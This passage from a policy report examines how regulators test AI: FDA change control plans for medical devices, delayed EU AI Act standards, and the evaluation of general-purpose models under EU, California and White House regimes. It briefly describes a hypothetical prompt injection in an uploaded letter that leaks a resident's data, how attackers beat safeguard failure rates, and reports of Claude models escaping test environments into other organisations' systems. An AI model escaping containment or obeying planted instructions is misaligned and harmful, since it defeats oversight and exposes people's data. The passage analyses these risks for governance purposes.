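Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation. A company that rarely retrains its model has little reason to write a plan, much as a detailed rule isn't worth writing for a handful of systems. Some companies may also have found it hard to predict which changes a plan could cover. *Indeterminate Change* (2024), an FDA Law Blog critique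 of the agency's draft guidance for devices in general, says it is unclear why one change involving heart-rhythm alarms in hospitals fell outside a plan when it seemed unlikely to add a new risk.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgical society, warns that without well-designed predetermined change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful updates. FDA has kept pressure on companies to use these plans by denying a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets the denial as confirming that the plans are the agency's preferred way to handle later changes.

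### What outsiders can see of the evidence

Hospitals and patients mostly depend on public summaries to learn how a manufacturer tested a device. Dabek and colleagues checked the public information on the 43 plans for four elements:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
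| All four | 72% |

For about 12 devices, then, the public summaries omitted at least one element. FDA may still have received it, since manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the summaries. But without the acceptance criteria, a hospital can't tell how much worse an update may perform before the manufacturer has to withhold the update.

The evidence for the original devices is often limited too. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a study of 903 devices, treats a clinical performance study and separate results by age and sex as relevant to whether a device will work more widely. In the study of 168 devices, only 73 public summaries (43.5%) gave patients' sex, and 26 (15.5%) gave their race or ethnicity. The manufacturers may have collected more than they published, but a hospital can't reweight results for its own patients, as the buyer in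 the foggy place did, if it doesn't know who was in the test.

### Changes nobody foresaw

The main objection to these plans is that they cover only changes somebody thought of in advance. For example, the manufacturer of the intensive-care monitor retrained the model to improve sensitivity and noticed that it could now also predict a crisis before it began. This ability might save lives, but the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new filing.

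FDA maintains that it can't judge a change nobody has described. The monitor's plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the agency had never considered how early a warning should come or how many false warnings nurses could tolerate. The manufacturer is also no worse off than it would be without a plan, because it can still use the ordinary route. When the manufacturer files again, FDA intends to concentrate on what has changed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance.

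This answers the safety objection better than it answers the complaint about delay. Some unforeseen changes are urgent, such as when hospitals buy a new scanner and an old model starts missing tumours. A manufacturer could prepare for that by including new scanners in its plan, with a minimum image quality and a test for each, as in the skin lesion example. But it would have to guess which kinds of change are likely, and the FDA wants the list of planned changes to be short.

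Software that retrains itself makes the problem harder. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests setting boundaries on them. The software would have to collect reliable diagnoses, run the test and reject a bad version without a person checking each step. This seems feasible where the right answer is soon known, such as whether a patient's blood pressure fell, but it is much harder where the diagnosis takes months.

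### Results that differ between hospitals

An update can also pass its test but fail at a particular hospital because of distribution shift. Suppose the 500 cases for update A came from five hospitals, 100 from each, and the model finds 95 at each of four hospitals and 80 at the fifth. The update passes with 460 in total, although it misses one case in five at the fifth hospital.

The plan could apply the limit to each hospital separately. The four good hospitals would then pass with lower bounds of about 0.907, and the fifth would fail at about 0.72. This requires more cases and still gives no result for the hundreds of hospitals outside the test.

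One remedy is to let the model differ between sites. The FDA's guidance allows local adaptations if the plan explains what conditions justify them, and its ventilator example involves retraining for particular sites. But each local version needs its own evidence, and a small hospital may have too few patients to provide it.

Another remedy is monitoring after release. Paulsen, an FDA official, cites a 2024 article in which agency leaders saw a growing case for tracking how well AI works at the sites that use it. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track real-world performance and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. But missed diseases are as hard to notice as missed tanks, because a hospital would learn of a miss only if somebody diagnosed the patient later. A hospital with five confirmed cases a month would also take nearly two years to collect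 the 114 cases needed in the example.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Three experts supported the idea in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A centre that tests a model on its own patients avoids much of the gap between test conditions and actual use. The proposal would do little for a rural hospital that buys its software from a company.

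### Monitoring and generative devices in 2025 and 2026

FDA has been paying more attention to what happens after release. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance from 2025 that discusses plans for detecting data drift. In the same year, the agency asked the public for practical ways to measure real-world performance, including for generative AI, with comments due by 1 December. Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* is a summary of the request written for companies. Congress also ordered FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after release.

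At the same time, the agency relaxed oversight of some low-risk tools and of decision support whose reasoning a clinician can check independently, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. With such decision support, clinicians take over part of the regulator's job, which works only if they have time to check the reasoning.

Devices that use generative AI fit the existing system poorly, because their answers vary and can include invented facts. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found none that FDA had authorised. In March, FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

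On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices (FDA, 2026). The agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them, according to the law firm Covington in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper contains 26 questions on subjects including risk, "competency-based" evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards, and agents, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

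Under one idea in the paper, the developer of a general-purpose model could give FDA a master file about it, which the agency would use when reviewing other companies' devices built on that model. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). FDA would therefore still base its review on each device's intended use. A change control plan would be harder to write, because a device maker may not know what its supplier will change in the next version of the model.

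Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This could suit a tool whose errors quickly become obvious, such as one that drafts a letter for a doctor to correct. It would be risky for a chatbot that tells people whether they need a doctor, since patients it wrongly reassures may never report back.

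The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October, FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year included AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For now, the maker of a generative device still has to apply under the existing rules, because the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

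## The EU's rules for high-risk AI and the technical standards they rely on

A US device maker has to show the FDA its test plan before relying on it for later updates. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells software for screening CVs will assess its own product, without an outside reviewer. The Act sets general duties and leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Most of that detail does not exist yet, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties in July 2026.

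### What the Act leaves the developer to decide

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

The table summarises five duties from the text of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

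| Duty | What the Act requires | What the maker of a CV screener must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the rest is acceptable | Which harms to look for, such as rejecting people with career breaks, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Data quality | Use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative | Which countries, jobs and groups the CVs must cover, and how many CVs to collect from each |
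| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions | What counts as a correct ranking, which metric to use and what score is enough |
| Robustness | Cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies | Which variations to test, such as scanned CVs, and how far a score may move |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, monitor and override the system | What recruiters see, and whether anyone looks at rejected CVs |

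The company must also test its system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Every CV screener therefore needs a pass mark, which the company chooses. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, these are mostly management-based requirements that include principles such as "appropriate".

Accuracy is especially hard to define here, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well. The company could treat past recruiters' decisions as the right answers, but then a model that copied their prejudices would get a high score.

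Fairness raises a similar problem. In this invented example, recruiters have labelled 80 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women as suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants whom the tool selects | 64 of 80 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Selected applicants who are suitable | 64 of 80 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All applicants whom the tool selects | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The tool treats men and women equally on the first two measures, but women's impact ratio, the figure that New York City requires, is only 0.5. To raise it to 0.8 without selecting fewer men, the tool would have to select 24 more women, but the recruiters labelled only eight of the remaining women as suitable. Whether that would be an improvement depends largely on how fair the recruiters' labels were. The Act does not specify which measure to use.

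### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For high-risk AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, to write the standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that since 1985, EU legislation has set "essential requirements" and standards have supplied the technical details.

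Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do can gain a presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal duties that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

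Suppose an inspector thinks a company tested its CV screener on too few applicants over 50. If a cited standard required 300 CVs from each age group, the company could show it had used 300, and the inspector would have to prove that the system broke the law anyway. Without such a standard, the company would have to justify the number it chose.

Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment bodies have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. The first outsider to question a CV screener's pass mark may therefore be an inspector or a judge, and that may not happen until the product has been in use for years.

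### From the first request to the postponement

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In April 2025 the two bodies warned that the standards would not be ready until 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In June 2025 the Commission amended its request to match the final law and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

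About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. The Commission also decided that an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, could not meet the Act's quality management duty, partly because it was based on a different concept of risk. Such differences matter because a company can protect itself well against lawsuits and lost customers without doing much to protect the people its software rejects.

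In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could skip its final formal vote if the public enquiry was positive. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The measures also included small drafting groups, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Both steps give outsiders less influence over the first version, which companies will build to.

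The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on set final dates if that took too long. The European Parliament and the Council of member states removed the link to standards and kept the final dates. They adopted the change in June 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July.

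| High-risk systems | Original date | Date that now applies |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The start dates for the duties no longer depend on the standards, so companies know when they must comply but could have to do so without a standard to follow.

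The postponement also exempts more products, because a system already on sale when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawfully supplied unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells its CV screener in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

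The exemption may also discourage vendors from improving old models, since a major redesign would trigger the full duties. FDA's change control plans instead encourage vendors to improve their models.

### One standard in force

In late October 2026, only one of the standards requested by the Commission had legal effect. The table combines a July list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, with later records, including the project entry *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body.

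| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, with legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| Data quality, and a related standard on bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
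| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project listed as begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project listed as begun on 4 August 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness, the subjects closest to testing, therefore seem to be among the furthest behind. The August start dates of their projects may partly reflect a reorganisation of older drafting work, but neither project was on Luxembourg's list of major standards in July.

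The quality management standard took about a year to go from public comment to legal effect. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went out for comment in autumn 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to take effect when the duties for CV screening begin, which would leave companies almost no time to apply it beforehand.

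### A process without a pass mark

The published standard covers how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Under the Act, such a system must include procedures for testing and validation, but a standard this general can't be expected to set a pass mark for ranking CVs. A vendor that follows it will be presumed to manage quality properly, but will still have to justify its own accuracy score.

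The accuracy standard may not specify the score either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's planned scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a standard can define how to count errors and report results, but it can hardly set one score for CV screeners, exam-marking software and credit checks.

This could be a problem when the Commission reviews the drafts. Under its checklist, standards should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", with reproducible tests that can show objectively whether a product meets the legal requirements. A general standard can make a measurement reproducible, but it can't show that the result is good enough unless it sets a pass mark.

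Galisai (2026) proposes general standards that set the process and the form of the evidence, with additional documents for each sector that set thresholds and acceptance criteria. For CV screening, the general standards might require separate error rates for each group of applicants, and a hiring document could set the largest acceptable difference between them. The general standards can be ready before every use is known, but somebody would still have to choose the limits, and the proposal requires more documents from a standards system that has been slow to produce the first ten.

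### Detail for companies, protection for applicants

Companies can reasonably object to duties that take effect before the standards are available. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) argues that standards can reduce legal uncertainty, create equal conditions for competitors and spare companies the cost of developing their own solutions. A small vendor of hiring software would benefit most, because it may have no lawyer who can judge what "sufficiently representative" means. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, and the lower of the two limits applies to small companies.

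Inspectors also need the detail that standards provide. The European Commission, explaining the postponement, described standards as "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty" because they help authorities know what to check. Without them, inspectors in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same CV screener.

Civil society groups objected that the postponement leaves people unprotected. If a biased screening system wrongly rejects 50 qualified applicants a month, a sixteen-month delay means 800 more wrongful rejections. EU equality and data protection law still applies during the delay, but a rejected applicant will rarely have the evidence to use it. The AI Act's duties to keep logs and document tests would make such evidence easier to obtain.

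Some of these duties depend little on a standard. A company can keep logs, describe its training data and publish its error rates before anyone defines an appropriate level of accuracy. Parliament and the Council could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that need a threshold. Companies would have had to adapt twice, and some would have kept the wrong records, but inspectors and researchers would have had evidence from real products for setting the thresholds.

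Removing the link between the duties and the standards was probably wise. If duties start only when a committee finishes the standards, companies that sit on the committee and dislike the duties have a reason to work slowly. The Commission's proposal limited this risk with its final dates.

### Who may write standards about rights

In the invented hiring example, choosing between equal selection rates and equal treatment of "suitable" applicants means deciding what equality is. The planned standard on bias covers "concepts, measures and requirements". If the Commission cited a standard that required only equal treatment of "suitable" applicants, a vendor whose tool selected women at half the rate of men might gain a presumption of conformity. An authority would then have to prove that the tool broke the Act's requirements.

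Hadfield and Clark object to leaving political choices to engineering committees. Their objection is especially strong in the EU, because the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, also insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights. At a hearing summarised in EESC (2026), Guido De Jongh of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that standards had historically been made by and for businesses, and that participation fees kept non-commercial groups out.

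Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings made public. The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

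The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaign group wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent. A head count also doesn't measure influence. Non-corporate groups do hold some important positions. An association for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the risk and quality management standards, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness.

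Public bodies can also check the committee's work. Commission officials observe its meetings, the Commission reviews every standard before citing it, and Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. However, the Commission cannot interfere with technical content that complies with the law. This is a weakness where the law is vague, because several choices of fairness measure may be consistent with a word like "appropriate". A committee can then present its choice as technical content.

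The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in the case and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of the standards. She still urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open about their procedures. Her decision concerns how the Commission supervises the work and doesn't settle whether a committee should make choices about rights at all.

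If the committee leaves out a fairness measure, each vendor will choose one privately, which is not much more democratic. A public body would be better placed to choose the measure and the limit. The Act lets the Commission do this by writing common specifications, which, like the standards, create a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use them. It has instead been preparing guidelines in case the standards are late again, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, but guidelines do not create that presumption.

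### Too prescriptive or too open

Critics of the Act could see the delay as proof that it was too prescriptive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. The EU acknowledges in the amending regulation that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

But the regulation attributes that burden to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Companies were waiting to be told what "appropriate" meant, which suggests that the Act was too open to apply without further rules. The remedy fits this reading, because the legislators changed the dates and left the articles on risk management, human oversight and accuracy unchanged. More time would not have helped if those articles had prescribed the wrong tests.

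Raposo's complaint can still be right, because a law can demand too much work without being specific about any of it. A CV-screening vendor has to manage risks, check data, keep logs, write documentation and arrange human oversight, and it may not know when it has done enough of each. Removing some duties would reduce the vendor's workload, but the vendor would still have to guess what the remaining ones required.

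The delay is also weak evidence about the law's design because it has other causes. The committee began with a request that predated the final Act and received the amended request about two months before the new deadline. Reaching consensus among 34 national bodies is slow on any subject, and a more detailed law would have moved some of the same disputes into Parliament. However, the drafters could have foreseen that a law leaving details to standards would need them in time, and they set the original start date before any of those standards existed.

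## Testing general-purpose models that have no single use

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a product's purpose, which the vendor of a CV screener knows. The company that trained the language model inside the screener may not know the screener exists. Customers have also turned the same model into tutors, coding tools and legal assistants. Developers and governments therefore mostly test such a model for danger rather than for how well it does a particular task.

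### How capability and safeguard tests work

Some abilities would be dangerous in almost any product. A model that can break into a hospital's network is a danger whether it is released as a tutor or a coding tool. Testers can therefore look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone do serious harm, before the model has any customers. They usually focus on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could act outside human control.

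In a capability test, testers give the model practice tasks, such as breaking into a dummy network, and count how many it completes. They first try to work around its refusals, because a determined attacker would do the same. If the score reaches a limit, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering out harmful requests and answers, and closing the accounts of people who misuse the service. In a second kind of test, testers act as attackers and count how often they get past these safeguards.

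The details of the procedure matter as much here as they did for the braking camera. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 20% on a set of 200 hacking tasks, and the model completes 12 of them (6%) with one attempt at each. If every task had the same 6% chance and the attempts were independent, five attempts at each would give an expected score of

1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%

and the same model would fail. In practice the rise would probably be smaller, because some tasks would stay out of the model's reach however often it tried. But a limit of 20% means little until somebody also fixes the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. This is the elicitation problem that led Schuett and colleagues to keep evaluation requirements abstract.

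Safeguard scores have a similar weakness. If 5 of 1,000 harmful prompts get through, the failure rate is 0.5%. An attacker who can try 500 different prompts has about a 92% chance that at least one works, again assuming independence. If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts and the attacker can't open another, the chance is about 5%. Under a limit on the failure rate per prompt, the two services would count as equally safe. Neither figure would hold if the company let people download the model, because they could retrain it to stop refusing and there would be no account to close.

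### What a hacking score tells a housing office

Suppose a city builds a housing benefit adviser on this model. The developer reports that the model scored 6% on the hacking tasks, below the developer's limit, and that its safeguards failed 0.5% of the time. The city can infer that a resident who asks the adviser for help breaking into a network probably won't get it. The city could hardly have found this out itself, and thousands of other buyers can use the same result. By Kaplow's reasoning, a test that so many people rely on is worth doing thoroughly once.

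The scores don't measure the quality of the advice. A model with no hacking ability may still tell one eligible family in ten that they don't qualify. To measure this error rate, the city would need several hundred past applications with decisions it trusts, and separate results for groups such as families with irregular incomes. With 400 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for a first decision about whether to go ahead.

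The finished product can also create dangers that the model test did not cover. If the adviser can open residents' files to fill in forms, somebody might hide an instruction in an uploaded letter to make the adviser reveal a neighbour's income. That attack requires no skill at breaking into networks, so the hacking score doesn't measure the risk. If the city retrains the model on its own case files, the safeguards may weaken, and the 0.5% figure may no longer hold.

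A high hacking score is also hard to interpret without knowing how the model will be used. Hacking ability helps a security firm find holes in its clients' systems before criminals do, so a sensible limit for a public chatbot may be too strict for a service that admits only vetted defenders. Capability testing therefore only postpones the question of use. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, adds that there is little agreement about the main risks or how they might arise. It also says it is "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

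### Who decides in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers. All are mainly management-based, so the developer writes much of the plan, but they differ in how much anyone else can change it.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties, with a voluntary code for showing compliance | Binding | Voluntary |
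| Who chooses the tests | The developer, for risks that the code names | The developer, in a framework it publishes | The developer, for risks that the Accord names |
| Who sets the pass mark | The developer, but the European Commission can challenge it | The developer | The developer, with no common mark so far |
| Outside assessment | Expected under the code, with exceptions | The developer must disclose how it uses outside assessors | Every company hires an auditor or evaluator |
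| After a failure | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can order a withdrawal or impose a fine | The developer must do what its framework promises, or risk a fine | The company fixes the problem under the eye of a board committee |

In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give the firms that build on it information about its abilities and limits. The housing office could use that information to plan its own tests. The AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

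The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and justify the level they accept. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code therefore fixes the property to be tested and lets the developer choose the metric, procedure and pass mark.

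Developers may rely on the code to show that they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they do, as following a harmonised standard would. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, so a developer that set itself an easy limit could still face a harder test. It can also restrict or withdraw the model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

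California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they respond when a model reaches one. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

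A company can therefore fail its own test without breaking the law, but it must follow what its framework says about failing. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

Suppose the model that completed 27% of the hacking tasks belongs to a company whose framework requires stronger safeguards above 20%. Under SB 53, the company must either add those safeguards or raise the limit, say to 30%, and publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Researchers and journalists would then see that the limit had moved just after a model exceeded it, which might embarrass the company but would not stop the release. In the EU, the company would have to convince the Commission that the new limit was acceptable.

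### An audit of whether controls work "as intended"

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The signatories promised four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

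- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks these controls and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

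The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

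The Accord initially had no dates. In December the White House published a timetable, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The timetable includes no deadline for the auditors to finish.

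These dates are awkward because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they may have to audit against. Starting early lets auditors point out when a draft standard is too vague to check. But auditors who help write a standard will later be judging partly their own work.

A bigger limitation is what the auditors are asked to assess. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the external assessments cover whether a company's control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended". Somebody else has to decide whether the intended performance is good enough. If a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of attempts to misuse its model and it catches 61%, the monitor is operating as intended, and the auditor could approve it even though almost four in ten attempts succeed.

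That decision could come from the minimum standards due in January, if they include numerical limits. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, but they share an interest in limits that their current models meet. As with standards committees, a public body would have to set or approve the limits for the public to learn much about safety from the audits.

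### A federal test whose metrics are secret

A US executive order signed on 2 June 2026 (Newsday, 2026) created a framework for federal agencies to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Separately, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations of those early versions.

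Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the White House's voluntary framework as a way to test the hacking abilities of advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House announced the finished framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it.

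In a letter dated 9 September 2026, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

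There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, as with the Pentagon's independent test set, and published hacking tasks might also help criminals. Those reasons apply much less to the metric or the consequences of a bad score. If these aren't published, a hospital that hears a model has been through federal testing can't tell whether the model did well, or whether anything would have happened if it hadn't.

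Test results from the month before release could be useful to other parts of government. The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, so access to these results would give military testers a head start. They would still have to check whether the model can summarise an intelligence report correctly, because a hacking test doesn't measure that.

### Assessors inside the companies

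Third-party assessment is testing or review by a body that is neither the developer nor the user. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists proposals for audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models against specific claims, a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies.

Two developers adopted the last of these in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

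| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company may change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

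An outsider who sends prompts to a finished model sees only its answers. An assessor with this kind of inside access can also ask how many versions the company trained, which results it left out of its report, and whether the safeguards in the test match the ones in the product. In the hacking example, an inside assessor could notice that the company had tried both one attempt and five before choosing which score to publish.

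Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work on site. The comparison fits their access better than their powers, because METR can only report what it finds, while bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. Schuett and colleagues also suggested putting people in developers' offices, but they had regulators in mind.

OpenAI's terms leave two further gaps. An assessor who keeps to an agreed scope may never look at the part of the company where the problem is. And when companies replace their models every few months, a delayed report may appear after the next release and describe a model that many customers have stopped using. A fixed maximum delay, with an exception for security holes the company is still repairing, would limit this second problem.

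Since the Accord accepts an "external auditor or evaluator", these arrangements might count towards the December deadline. That would be reasonable given the assessors' skills, but their task is somewhat different from an audit, because an evaluator tries to discover what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company's controls work. New York's hiring law specifies which ties disqualify an auditor. Without similar rules from the companies or the White House, no one could judge whether these auditors are independent.

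### NIST's platform for testing models on hidden data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the opposite approach and tests how well a model does particular jobs. In July, NIST (2026) published a road map for its voluntary Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations submit data and a task to the platform, and developers submit models. NIST runs each model on data the developer has not seen and publishes the score and its uncertainty on a public leaderboard.

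The platform began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their size and metric:

| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
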